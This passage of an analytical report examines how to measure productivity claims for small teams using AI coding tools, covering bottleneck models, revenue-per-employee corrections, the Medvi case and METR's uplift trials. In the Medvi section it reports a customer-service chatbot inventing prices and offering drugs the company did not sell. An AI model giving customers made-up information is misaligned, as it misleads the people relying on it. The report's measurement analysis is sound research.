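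A simplified case with a single stage shows where the 26% ceiling mentioned earlier comes from. In this case, code and human effort have equal weight, and human effort stays fixed. With σ at 0.25, the formula raises the growth factor for code to the power of −3, so doubling the code gives 2^−3, or 0.125. The average of 0.125 for code and 1 for the unchanged human effort is 0.5625. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.21, so output rises by 21%. If code grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and the average falls to 0.5, which limits output to 1.26 times its original level.

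The researchers' full model has six stages, from lines of code to releases, and gives the earlier work a weight of 0.75 at each. They chose this weight and the elasticity together to best match the measured effects of autocomplete. The fit is fairly good. Starting from the 228% increase in lines of code, the formula gives gains of 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36%), 19% for pull requests (11%), 13% for repositories (14%) and 9% for releases (10%).

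With the same values, the formula predicts that unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, compared with 9% for autocomplete. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, more than the formula allows from extra code alone. If the model is right, agents must also be helping with later stages, and the researchers interpret their results the same way.

The value of 0.25 is quite uncertain, however, because it comes from one tool and the model assumes every stage works the same way. Docker doesn't write code, yet its effects also shrink, from 183% for lines of code to 12% for releases, so some of the shrinkage may come from how the measures respond to a busy period rather than from a bottleneck. The ceiling is also very sensitive to the elasticity. In the simplified case, unlimited code would double output if σ were 0.5 and multiply it by eight if σ were 0.75.

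### Reviewing less, or letting agents review

The ceiling also depends on human effort staying fixed, and a small team may be able to change that. In the simplified case, if the team could review twice as many changes in the same time, ten times as much code would raise output by a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.26. A founder working alone can make that change in a day by deciding to read less of the code. Established firms find it harder. Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that review times rose after firms adopted agents.

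Some people think everyone should stop reviewing code by hand. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people approve an agent's work because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval gives little assurance. On this view, agents can review every change more cheaply, and keeping a human reviewer loses the time that AI saved.

Many projects already work this way. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular GitHub repositories. They found no recorded review for 61% of them, and agents alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. Somebody may have read the code without leaving a comment. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, at least one person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human ones. But about a quarter of the human comments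 on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human requests.

Reviews by agents are not yet a full substitute for reviews by people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that code grew larger and more complex when developers adopted an agent's suggestions than when they adopted a person's. Between 85% and 87% of the reviews that agents started ended after the first comment. Wang and colleagues point out that if AI writes both the code and its automatic tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence that the code does what the user wanted.

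Code quality can decline even when a team seems to be moving faster. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) tracked projects before and after they adopted agents. In projects new to AI coding tools, commits rose by 36%, but warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 18% and the code's complexity by 35%. In projects that had already used AI in their code editors, complexity rose by 43% with no clear increase in commits. Complex code is harder to change safely, so later repairs may take up some of the time saved in the first months.

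A small team can therefore escape part of the limit by accepting more risk. That may be reasonable for an app that tracks houseplants, where a bug is a nuisance the founder can fix that evening, but it is a bad choice for software that handles payments or medical records. In either case, a count taken at launch reflects the time saved on review but not the later repairs, so it is better to measure output over at least the following six months.

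Review is only one of the later stages, so a team that no longer reads its code still has to decide what to build and find out whether customers like it. Eastwood recommends smaller teams as a first response to AI and reports Demirer's advice to move people towards the end of the process, where they release and maintain finished products.

### The measure to ask for

For a commercial product, the figures to look for are value added over at least a year and the share of customers who renewed. If the product is too new for that, monthly revenue received is better than annual recurring revenue (ARR), and the number of customers who stayed after their first few months is better than total sign-ups. The figures should be net of refunds. If prices have changed a lot, the number of paying customers helps show whether the team is serving more people or just charging them more.

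The right measure for an internal tool is the time it saves on a specific task, minus the time people spend maintaining it and correcting its mistakes. Sales and active users are poor measures because the tool has no revenue and its users may have no choice about using it. If a tool cuts the handling of an invoice from 12 minutes to 4 and the company handles 3,000 invoices a month, it saves 400 hours a month. If upkeep and corrections take 60 hours, the net gain is 340. Company records can confirm the number of invoices, and timing a sample of them is more reliable than asking staff how much faster they feel.

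One useful measure of an open-source project is how many other projects depend on it and keep installing its new versions. Their developers take a risk if it breaks, so their continued use is good evidence that it works. Downloads are less reliable because automated systems often download the same package every time they test a program. Stars, GitHub's version of a "like", are also weaker evidence because they take little effort to give. How quickly the maintainers fix reported bugs matters too, since a small team can use AI to publish far more software than it can maintain.

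## Counting everything that went into it

We can tell little about a team's productivity from its output until we also know what went into it. People usually quote revenue per employee, because it needs only two numbers and founders with good ones are happy to share them. It works reasonably well for comparing firms that operate in similar ways. *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) uses annual recurring revenue instead of revenue, and puts the median per employee at about $175,000 for private companies that sell software to businesses and about $400,000 for public ones. The fastest-growing AI startups that the investment firm Bessemer tracks averaged about $1.13 million per employee in their first year.

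But AI startups tend to employ fewer people than older software companies, and they buy far more from other firms, so a high figure may show only that most of their inputs are not on the payroll.

### What revenue per employee leaves out

Revenue per employee omits everyone a company pays but doesn't employ. If a founder replaces ten employees with ten full-time contractors, the ratio jumps even though the same number of people do the same work. Buying a service from another firm has the same effect because the supplier's staff aren't counted. A team inside a larger company can look small for a similar reason. The voice company ElevenLabs works in groups of five to ten people, according to Rike and Buchanan, but those groups share the company's sales staff and brand.

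Model usage is often the largest purchase. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, and Bessemer's fastest-growing startups averaged about 25% in 2025. Their $1.13 million of revenue per employee left about $280,000 in gross profit. If a public software company has a 75% gross margin, an assumed but not unusual figure, its $400,000 of revenue per employee leaves $300,000. By this measure, the startups' apparent lead over public companies disappears, although they remain well ahead of the median private company.

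Long hours also inflate the ratio. A founder who works 80 hours a week counts as one employee, the same as someone who works 35. Months of unpaid work before launch usually don't count. Equipment usually doesn't either, so a team that owns a room full of servers looks the same as a team with five laptops.

An existing audience is harder to value because it doesn't appear in the accounts. Ascend, a travel service for executives, used Claude Code to automate much of its marketing, and its ARR grew by 38% in six months without any new marketing staff. But it started with $20 million of ARR and more than 650 clients, which a new company would have needed years to find. One way to value an audience is to estimate what reaching the same customers through advertising would cost. If 20,000 of an app's customers came from the founder's followers, and advertising would have cost $40 per customer, the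 founder's following was an unrecorded input worth $800,000.

A boom in demand can raise revenue with no change in how the team works. Software costs little to copy, so a team that built its product last year can sell it to ten times as many people this year with hardly any extra work. Value added per hour then rises sharply, even though the tools have not made anyone build faster. Subtracting items from the accounts can't correct for this. The best check is to compare the team's results with those of other companies in the same market over the same months.

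### Correcting the figure in order

A hypothetical company has five employees and $10 million in revenue, or $2 million per employee. It also has ten full-time contractors and spends $6 million on model usage and other purchases.

Counting all the labour brings the number of workers to fifteen. Subtracting the $6 million of purchases from revenue leaves $4 million, or about $267,000 a person. The purchases must not include the contractors' pay, because the contractors now count as workers and their pay is part of what the fifteen people produced.

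Treating the contractors as suppliers would also be consistent. If they cost $1.2 million, the company's value added falls to $2.8 million, or $560,000 for each of the five employees. But a company can raise that figure by moving its lowest-paid work to contractors, so it is safer to include them in the headcount. Leaving the contractors out of both the purchases and the headcount would wrongly give $800,000 per employee.

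The third step is to divide value added by hours worked. If the employees each work 3,000 hours a year and the contractors 2,000, the total is 35,000 hours and value added is $114 an hour.

The last step is to account for capital. Suppose the company owns servers that cost $1.5 million and will last three years. They lose $500,000 of value a year, and the money tied up in them could have earned perhaps another $150,000 elsewhere. Subtracting both leaves $3.35 million, or $96 an hour.

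| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | $10 million / 5 employees | $2,000,000 each |
| Count all workers | $10 million / 15 workers | $667,000 each |
| Subtract purchases | $4 million / 15 workers | $267,000 each |
| Use hours | $4 million / 35,000 hours | $114 an hour |
| Charge for capital | $3.35 million / 35,000 hours | $96 an hour |

At 2,000 hours a year, the headline figure would be $1,000 an hour, more than ten times the corrected one. The company may still be doing very well. Finding out would require making the same corrections for a comparable company without AI tools, because correcting only one company's figure would be just as misleading as the headline.

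Outsiders rarely have all these numbers. Purchases and contractors usually matter most, so they are the first things to ask about. If a founder gives the company's revenue but can't say how many contractors it uses, no one can check a claim about its productivity.

### Medvi's two employees

Medvi shows how much a headcount can leave out. The *New York Times* profiled the company on 2 April 2026, in the article that The Star republished. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, had taught himself to code as a boy and once run a watch-subscription company that had 60 staff and never made a profit. He started Medvi at home in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. It opened in September 2024, gained 300 customers in its first month and had 250,000 by the end of 2025. The *Times* saw the accounts behind its $401 million of sales in 2025, and reported that it was on track for $1.8 billion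 in 2026.

Other firms did most of the work of getting drugs to patients. CareValidate supplied software and a network of doctors who write prescriptions. CareValidate and a similar firm, OpenLoop Health, handled pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. At first, calls from customers who wanted to talk to a person went to Gallagher's phone, but after more than 1,000 calls he turned to the two firms' customer service programs. He also hired two contract engineers, a law firm, an accounting firm and agencies to buy advertising. Gallagher worked nearly all the time he wasn't sleeping, showering or with his children.

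The profile's figures allow a rough correction. Medvi's net profit was $65 million, or 16.2% of sales. Value added is mainly profit plus pay, and Medvi had only two people on the payroll, so its value added was probably not much more than $65 million. Up to $336 million, or 84% of sales, therefore went on marketing, software and fees to the telehealth platforms.

That still leaves more than $32 million for each brother. The figure is so high because a company's owners keep the profit no matter how many outsiders do the work, and almost all of Medvi's workers were outsiders. Hims & Hers, an older competitor, had $2.4 billion of revenue and 2,442 employees in 2025. At the same revenue per employee, Medvi would have needed about 400 people. This estimate is rough because Hims also buys services from other firms, but the number of people involved was probably much closer to 400 than to two.

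Some of those people found the customers. *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) describes a lawsuit by The Offer, an affiliate marketing firm that Medvi paid for each customer it brought in. They signed their contract in September 2024, the month Medvi opened. The Offer says it brought Medvi "tens of millions of dollars" in revenue a month, while Medvi's sales in 2025 averaged $33 million a month. The Offer has reason to exaggerate because it is suing for money. Gallagher told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising went through affiliates, though he said this some months after the two firms fell out. Even 30% would be a large contribution from people outside the headcount.

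Medvi also entered its market at a very good time. US law generally bars pharmacies from making copies of approved drugs, but it allows some copying during a shortage. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the official shortages of the two main weight-loss drugs ended in December 2024 and February 2025. Medvi opened before either ended. Its first-month price of $179 was similar to its competitors', which suggests that its advantage was in marketing rather than cheaper production.

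Very little of this concerns coding. Gallagher used AI to code his website and connect his software systems, which probably saved him from hiring a few programmers at the start. But CareValidate's software connected patients with doctors and pharmacies, and Gallagher later paid engineers to help with his own software. His use of AI was more distinctive in advertising and customer service. The chatbot sometimes invented prices, which Gallagher honoured, and it offered hair-loss drugs that Medvi didn't sell. "It's not an AI company, but I did it with AI," he told the *Times*. The case shows that one person could use AI coding tools to build an online shop on top of other companies' systems. That is useful, but it is far from a productivity gain on the scale of the sales figure.

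### The criticism and Gallagher's replies

Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* points out that the $1.8 billion figure was projected sales, not a valuation, and argues that Medvi owed its success mostly to deceptive marketing. Medvi's website had shown other people's before-and-after photographs with AI-swapped faces. On 3 April Buntz found more than 5,000 active Facebook advertisements for Medvi, many under the names of doctors who did not seem to exist, such as "Professor Albust Dongledore".

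The *Times* later revised the profile. In an editors' note, the paper acknowledged that the profile should have mentioned the legal and regulatory actions against Medvi, according to Harrison Dupré in *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article*.

The Food and Drug Administration's warning letter objecting to how Medvi labelled and described its drugs is dated 20 February 2026, six weeks before the profile. Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among about 30 companies that received such letters. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports that the agency sent 25 more to telehealth firms in June. Consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in September 2025 to investigate Medvi and five other firms, according to Moneywise. Hughes's *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*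 (2026) reports that the FTC sued Hims, a large seller of these drugs, in July 2026, and that Hims called the claims "baseless".

Keeler counted four federal lawsuits and one state case involving Medvi by early April:

- Two of the federal suits concerned unwanted text messages. The plaintiff in one withdrew it after Medvi failed to respond. In the other, Medvi denied sending unlawful texts.
- A third, from March 2026, accuses Medvi of profiting from affiliates' spam emails.
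- The fourth is against OpenLoop and a pharmacy, not Medvi. It alleges that they sold weight-loss tablets with no proven effect, which the plaintiff had bought through Medvi.
- The state case is The Offer's claim for about $1.06 million in unpaid invoices. Gallagher told the court that Medvi had the money but chose not to pay. In March a judge granted orders allowing The Offer to secure the full amount against the assets of Medvi and of Gallagher personally, before any final verdict.

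These disputes also affect the productivity figure. The plaintiffs in the spam suit seek $1,000 per email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. If they won everything they asked for, which is unlikely, Medvi would owe at least $100 million, more than its 2025 profit. If some customers paid for tablets that did nothing, revenue from those sales overstates the value Medvi gave its users.

Gallagher answered some of the criticism in a statement on 8 April. He said the FDA's letter concerned medvi.io, an affiliate's site, and that his company had never received a letter from the agency. Buntz notes that the FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC" and used a Medvi email address. In *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, Harrison Dupré reports asking when the site had passed to an affiliate and getting no reply. Gallagher also said that Medvi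 had only recently learned of the advertisements with AI-generated doctors and now prohibited them, and that he had "course-corrected" whenever problems arose.

Gallagher defended the business model in a post on X. He mocked critics for only now discovering affiliate marketing and white-label products (goods that one company supplies and another sells under its own brand), and argued that online clinics run this way make healthcare cheaper and easier to get. He may be right, but he is in effect describing Medvi as a sales operation that relies on other firms' labour. That kind of business is common, and it would explain Medvi's small staff without AI.

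### Lovable's growth in staff

Lovable sells an AI coding tool that people use to build apps by describing them. Rike and Buchanan report that it had 45 employees in July 2025 and 146 in March 2026, while its annual recurring revenue (ARR) rose from $100 million to more than $400 million. ARR quadrupled, but staff more than tripled, so ARR per employee rose only 23%, from about $2.2 million to $2.7 million.

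Even that 23% depends on which month is used. According to the headline of the TechCrunch report that Rike and Buchanan cite, Lovable added $100 million of revenue in the previous month. If it had about the same number of employees at the start of that month, its ARR per employee at that point was about $2.1 million, slightly less than in July. So for most of this period, ARR may have grown no faster than headcount, even though coding agents improved a great deal. Lovable also had to build a sales force. It has had a head of sales since ARR was about $200 million, and customers can buy its enterprise product only through sales staff.

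Still, $2.7 million is impressive, at almost seven times the median for public software companies. Some of the difference comes from the boom in demand for AI coding tools. Some may also come from the companies that supply the models, because a product like Lovable's improves when a better model comes out, even if Lovable's staff do nothing.

Outsiders don't know how much Lovable spends on purchases, so they can't say how much of its lead would remain after subtracting them. Cursor, a competitor, had a gross margin of 23% in April 2026. At that margin, Lovable would keep about $630,000 per employee after direct costs, which would be good for a software company. At 75%, it would keep about $2.1 million, which would be extraordinary. Either way, Lovable already had 45 people in July 2025, so it is only indirect evidence about teams of ten or fewer.

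### Computing power in place of labour

Coding agents also do work that people would otherwise do, but nobody counts them as workers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the best figures on this. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time. The ratio sometimes appears as 3.14 because Tunguz (2026) changed it to match pi, as a joke, in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*

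The ratio measures running time, not output. In eight hours an agent might finish a week's work, or it might wait for a test and then fail. OpenAI found that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The company expects its overall research progress to lag behind figures like this ratio. Friar (2026) repeated the ratio two days later in *The Work Now Within Reach* to show how agents help businesses, but omitted that warning.

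Tunguz uses the ratio to estimate output. He treats the agents as two extra shifts a day, assumes that half their work is wasted because it needs a person's help, and concludes that the researchers deliver about twice as much as before. His assumption about wasted work is too crude to support that conclusion. A task that succeeds after a one-line correction is hardly wasted, and OpenAI's figure leaves out the tasks that failed altogether.

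The median researcher's agents used $14 of computing a day in late March, according to Tunguz, and more than $600 a day by mid-August. OpenAI gives the August figure at the prices it charges customers, so its own costs may be lower. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day.

If a small team spends $600 per person per day on AI tools, that comes to $150,000 per person over a year of 250 working days. For an engineer who costs $300,000 a year, this raises total spending by half, so the engineer must produce at least 50% more to keep output per dollar the same. At $7,000 a day, the tools cost $1.75 million a year, and output would have to rise to almost seven times its previous level. Anyone who compares only output per person before and after adoption will miss this added cost, and will probably conclude that the heaviest users are the most productive.

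Replacing people with computing power can raise revenue per employee even when output stays the same. Suppose a company of four earns $1 million a year and buys almost nothing, so its revenue and its value added are both $250,000 a person. It then lets one person go, saving $200,000, and spends $250,000 on agents that do the same work. Revenue per employee rises to $333,000, even though costs have gone up by $50,000. Value added per person stays at $250,000, so it describes the change much better.

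Something like this may be happening inside OpenAI. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with faulty experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents, and one team has stopped the sessions. That frees people for other work, which is a gain if the agents cost less than the time they save is worth. Researchers also ran a record number of experiments each in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing capacity has grown a lot since 2025, so they might have run more experiments even without agents.

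Computing costs can also change faster than case studies are updated. Median usage at OpenAI rose more than fortyfold in less than five months, so a team's costs from the spring may be useless for judging what it built in the autumn. The costs should cover the same months as the output and include the full price of the computing. This applies even when a startup runs its agents on a supplier's free credits, because it will have to pay for the computing when the credits run out.

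## Estimating what the team would have done without AI

Even when we know what a team produced and what it used, we have to estimate what it would have done without AI, because nobody can observe that. Any error in the estimate carries over into the claimed gain. Suppose three people use AI to build an accounting app in four months. They worked six times as fast if the app would have taken them two years without AI, but only 1.5 times as fast if it would have taken six months.

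The table ranks five ways to make the estimate, from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Rough size of the error | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own guess | 1.5-fold for the average of a group | People misjudge how much time AI saves |
| An outside expert's estimate | Two- to threefold | The expert doesn't know the team or its code |
| The team's earlier record | 2.4-fold for one team | Luck, experience and changes in the market |
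| A matched team | Sevenfold with one match, 2.4-fold with many matches and earlier records | Differences that the matching missed |
| A randomised trial | Depends on the number of teams | People refuse to work without AI |

The errors for guesses and expert estimates come from experiments, while those for records and matched teams are illustrative calculations. A guess can be closer than a comparison with last year's output, but it ranks lower because people tend to err in the same direction, so asking more people doesn't help. In the comparison, however, luck averages out as researchers add teams.

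### Guesses by teams and experts

The best test of such guesses is METR's trial from early 2025, though its result for the tools is now out of date because coding agents barely worked at the time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects involved. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

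The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the programmers thought it had taken 80, so their estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5.

People can also underestimate the gain. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an early trial of GitHub Copilot in which freelancers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster but put their gain at about 35%. If both figures are cuts in time, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without Copilot took 44, and they thought it had taken 65. Their estimate was also off by a factor of about 1.5, but in the opposite direction.

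Even on very short tasks, it is hard to judge how much time AI saves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved only 7.5. On the easiest versions, they were 10 seconds slower with AI because using the chat window took longer than doing the task.

All these figures are averages over groups, and individual guesses vary more. A founder estimating how long a whole product would have taken without AI has far more to get wrong than a programmer estimating a two-hour task. The founder may also want to impress investors, which is a reason to exaggerate the time saved.

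Outside experts have less reason to exaggerate, but they may not be more accurate. Becker and colleagues described their trial in detail to economists and machine learning researchers and offered them up to $50 for an accurate forecast. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time tasks took by 39%, and the machine learning researchers predicted 38%. The tasks took nearly twice as long as either group predicted, a larger error than the programmers made in their own forecasts.

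These experts were predicting the result of an experiment, whereas an expert who assesses a small team can inspect the finished product. It is best to ask several experts separately, before they know how long the team took. They should estimate how long people with the same experience as the team would have needed without AI, because a specialist may finish in a week what takes a good general programmer a month. The spread of their estimates gives some idea of the error.

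### Earlier records and matched teams

A team's earlier record replaces opinion with data, but output varies from year to year for reasons other than AI. Suppose the logarithm of annual output has a standard deviation of s across teams, and that the correlation between two years for the same team is r. The standard deviation of the log of the ratio between the two years is then:

s × √(2 × (1 − r))

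If s is 1, a team one standard deviation above the typical team produces 2.7 times as much. If r is also 0.9, the formula gives 0.45. In 95% of cases, ordinary variation would then put this year's output between 1/2.4 and 2.4 times last year's. A doubling of output could therefore be ordinary variation, but a tenfold increase almost certainly isn't. These values of s and r are assumptions, and a new team has no past record to compare with.

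A team's past record also can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. The founders have another year of experience, and demand may have risen. Comparison with a matched team (one of similar size, skill and market that didn't adopt AI) accounts for some of these changes, because that team faced the same market in the same months. But two teams differ more from each other than one team differs from itself a year earlier. With a correlation of 0.5 between their outputs, ordinary variation could make one team's output seven times the other's.

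It is much better to use many matched teams and compare how much each team's output changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If output tripled for the team said to have gained from AI and rose by half for similar teams over the same period, the estimated gain is twofold. The 2.4-fold error remains when studying a single team, because that team's own luck still affects the result, but it mostly disappears with hundreds of teams on both sides. Chen and Stratton used this method on 718 firms, comparing those that had adopted AI tools with those that had not yet done so.

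A US government export ban in June 2026 created unusually good conditions for the method. It cut off access to Claude Fable 5 three days after developers first got it, and access returned 19 days later. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) covers 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the ban, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3.

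Hua also checked the matching. Neither group had Fable 5 in the weeks before its release or during the ban, so the gap between the groups should have been about the same in both periods. Although the two groups had looked very similar at the start, the gap differed by 2.6 points between the periods. This could be chance, but it is larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

The same data show why comparing developers with their own earlier record is not enough. When new Claude models came out at other times in 2026, developers who switched to them opened fewer pull requests in the following week. Developers who did not switch also opened fewer, so the new models probably did not cause the drop. Those who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests relative to those who did not, with a margin of error from −4.9% to +10.2%.

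None of this shows how much AI helps, because everyone in the study had a capable AI model throughout. Merging is also an easy test to pass. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% had been merged by the person who opened them. More than nine in ten pull requests were already being merged before Fable 5 arrived, so a better model could hardly raise the rate.

### METR's second trial

A randomised trial avoids the matching problem by assigning AI use at random, so on average the groups differ only in whether they use AI. The result can still be imprecise, and it applies only to the people and work in the trial. The 19% slowdown in METR's first trial had a margin of error from 2% to 39%. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if the effect of AI varied as much between populations as effects do in medical and economic trials, repeated trials could find anything from 55%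 less time to 193% more.

Experience is one reason for such variation. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that the average gain in the field experiments by Cui and colleagues came mostly from junior staff. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, and METR again chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. According to METR (2026), tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI helped.

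The estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, even though METR paid $50 an hour for work on their own projects. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and that AI saves one hour on each of five tasks and eight hours on each of the other five. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI helps little, the trial measures a saving of 10%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits.

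METR thinks these refusals affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing people are probably those who use AI most. Pay was also lower than the $150 an hour offered in the first trial, which may have put people off. Some who stayed were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the work without AI looked faster than it was.

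Developers who ran an agent often did something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Developers also produced different amounts of documentation and testing with AI than without it, so the finished work was not always comparable.

Another bias may work in the opposite direction. *Cyborg evals* argues that programmers who depend on AI are now slower without it than programmers were before AI existed. If so, a trial today could correctly measure how much people lose by giving up AI, yet overstate how much they have gained since 2021. A claim that small teams can do what no such team could do before requires a comparison with skilled people who were used to working without AI.

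METR's public data can also be used to check roughly for unusually large gains. One reader who reanalysed the data estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. The method pulls individual estimates towards the average, so the true maximum may be higher, but the submitted tasks show no sign of a fivefold or tenfold gain.

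### Speed and value

Gains in speed can differ from gains in value because people change what they work on when a task takes less time. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about both. The median reported gain in speed was threefold, but the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One question was how long respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

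METR gives an example of how the speedup on a week's tasks can exceed the gain in value. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's tasks would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the academic seems to work 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have spent 120 hours on the website, and may get little from it.

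METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value. Suppose a programmer used to spend four hours a day coding and four on other work, and AI makes coding four times as fast. The old day's work now takes five hours instead of eight, so the gain on old tasks is 1.6 times. If the programmer keeps coding for four hours a day and produces more code, the new day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the gain on new tasks is 2.5 times. The gain in value lies between the two, depending on how useful the extra code is.

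In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) gives a formula for the gain in value, assuming that people divide their time in the best way both before and after AI:

gain in value = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

β is the share of time that went on coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between code and other work. If σ is 0, extra code is useless without more of everything else, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. For the programmer above, that gives 1.6. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches g^β, which gives 2. If σ is 2, the gain is 2.5. The value of σ for a particular team is usually unknown, and METR tested a range for the same reason.

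The formula can turn an increase in code into an estimate of total productivity. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies, under standard assumptions, that its individual researchers have become more than twice as productive. For example, if σ is 1 and coding took a third of their time, the gain is the cube root of eight, or two. But the calculation assumes that each extra line of code is as useful as the old ones. METR's later assessment of Anthropic also drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

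Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusual. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how much the programmers in the first trial had overestimated their own gains.

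METR doubted most of the largest claims. Seven respondents put their gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't fit what agents could do at the time. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought the gain was in quantity rather than value. It had too little information about the remaining two. Seven people are too few to rule out tenfold gains, but the result is a good reason not to accept such a claim without seeing the work.

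### Estimates from work logs

Analysing records of what people did with an agent is a cheaper alternative to running a trial. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model used a summary of each session to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand. METR then divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, which it measured by counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

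The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain because the transcripts leave out work that people did without AI, people choose AI for tasks where they expect it to help, and the model tended to estimate longer times than people did. In a check against 34 human estimates, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three, with some larger misses.

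Some of the work would not have happened without AI. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that this was true of about three and a half of them, which accounted for 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand. Even when such work is useful, it makes the time savings look larger than the gain in value.

The person with the highest score, about 11.6, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. This is some evidence that a few power users get far more from agents than their colleagues do. It also suggests that METR's trials could miss part of the benefit, because they measured one task at a time. But this person was active in Claude Code for more than 11 hours a day on 26 days of the month, so anyone who compared only monthly output would credit AI with the effect of those long hours.

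### Giving everyone the same task

In its latest design, METR avoids the refusals by choosing the task itself and giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

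This is the gain from using one AI model instead of another. The gain over working by hand could be much larger if Opus 4.6 was already a great help on this task, but the pilot can't measure that. The task also had a clear numerical goal, which suits agents well.

The 1.8-fold speed-up on a demanding task can be consistent with Hua's finding that access to Fable 5 made almost no difference to ordinary work. Hua mostly compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.6, and measured whether people merged the code rather than how good it was. After access returned, developers named Fable 5 in only 27% of their pull requests.

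*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing people as they do tasks with the latest agent, then comparing those times with existing estimates for doing the same tasks by hand. One example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated at 80 hours by hand. Testing a new model on 50 tasks that each take about an hour with AI would cost roughly $10,000. That is cheap, but the accuracy of the result depends on the estimates for work by hand. An interpreter is also a well-known exercise with many public examples for an AI model to learn from, so a large gain on it might not carry over to a new product.

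### A trial of whole teams

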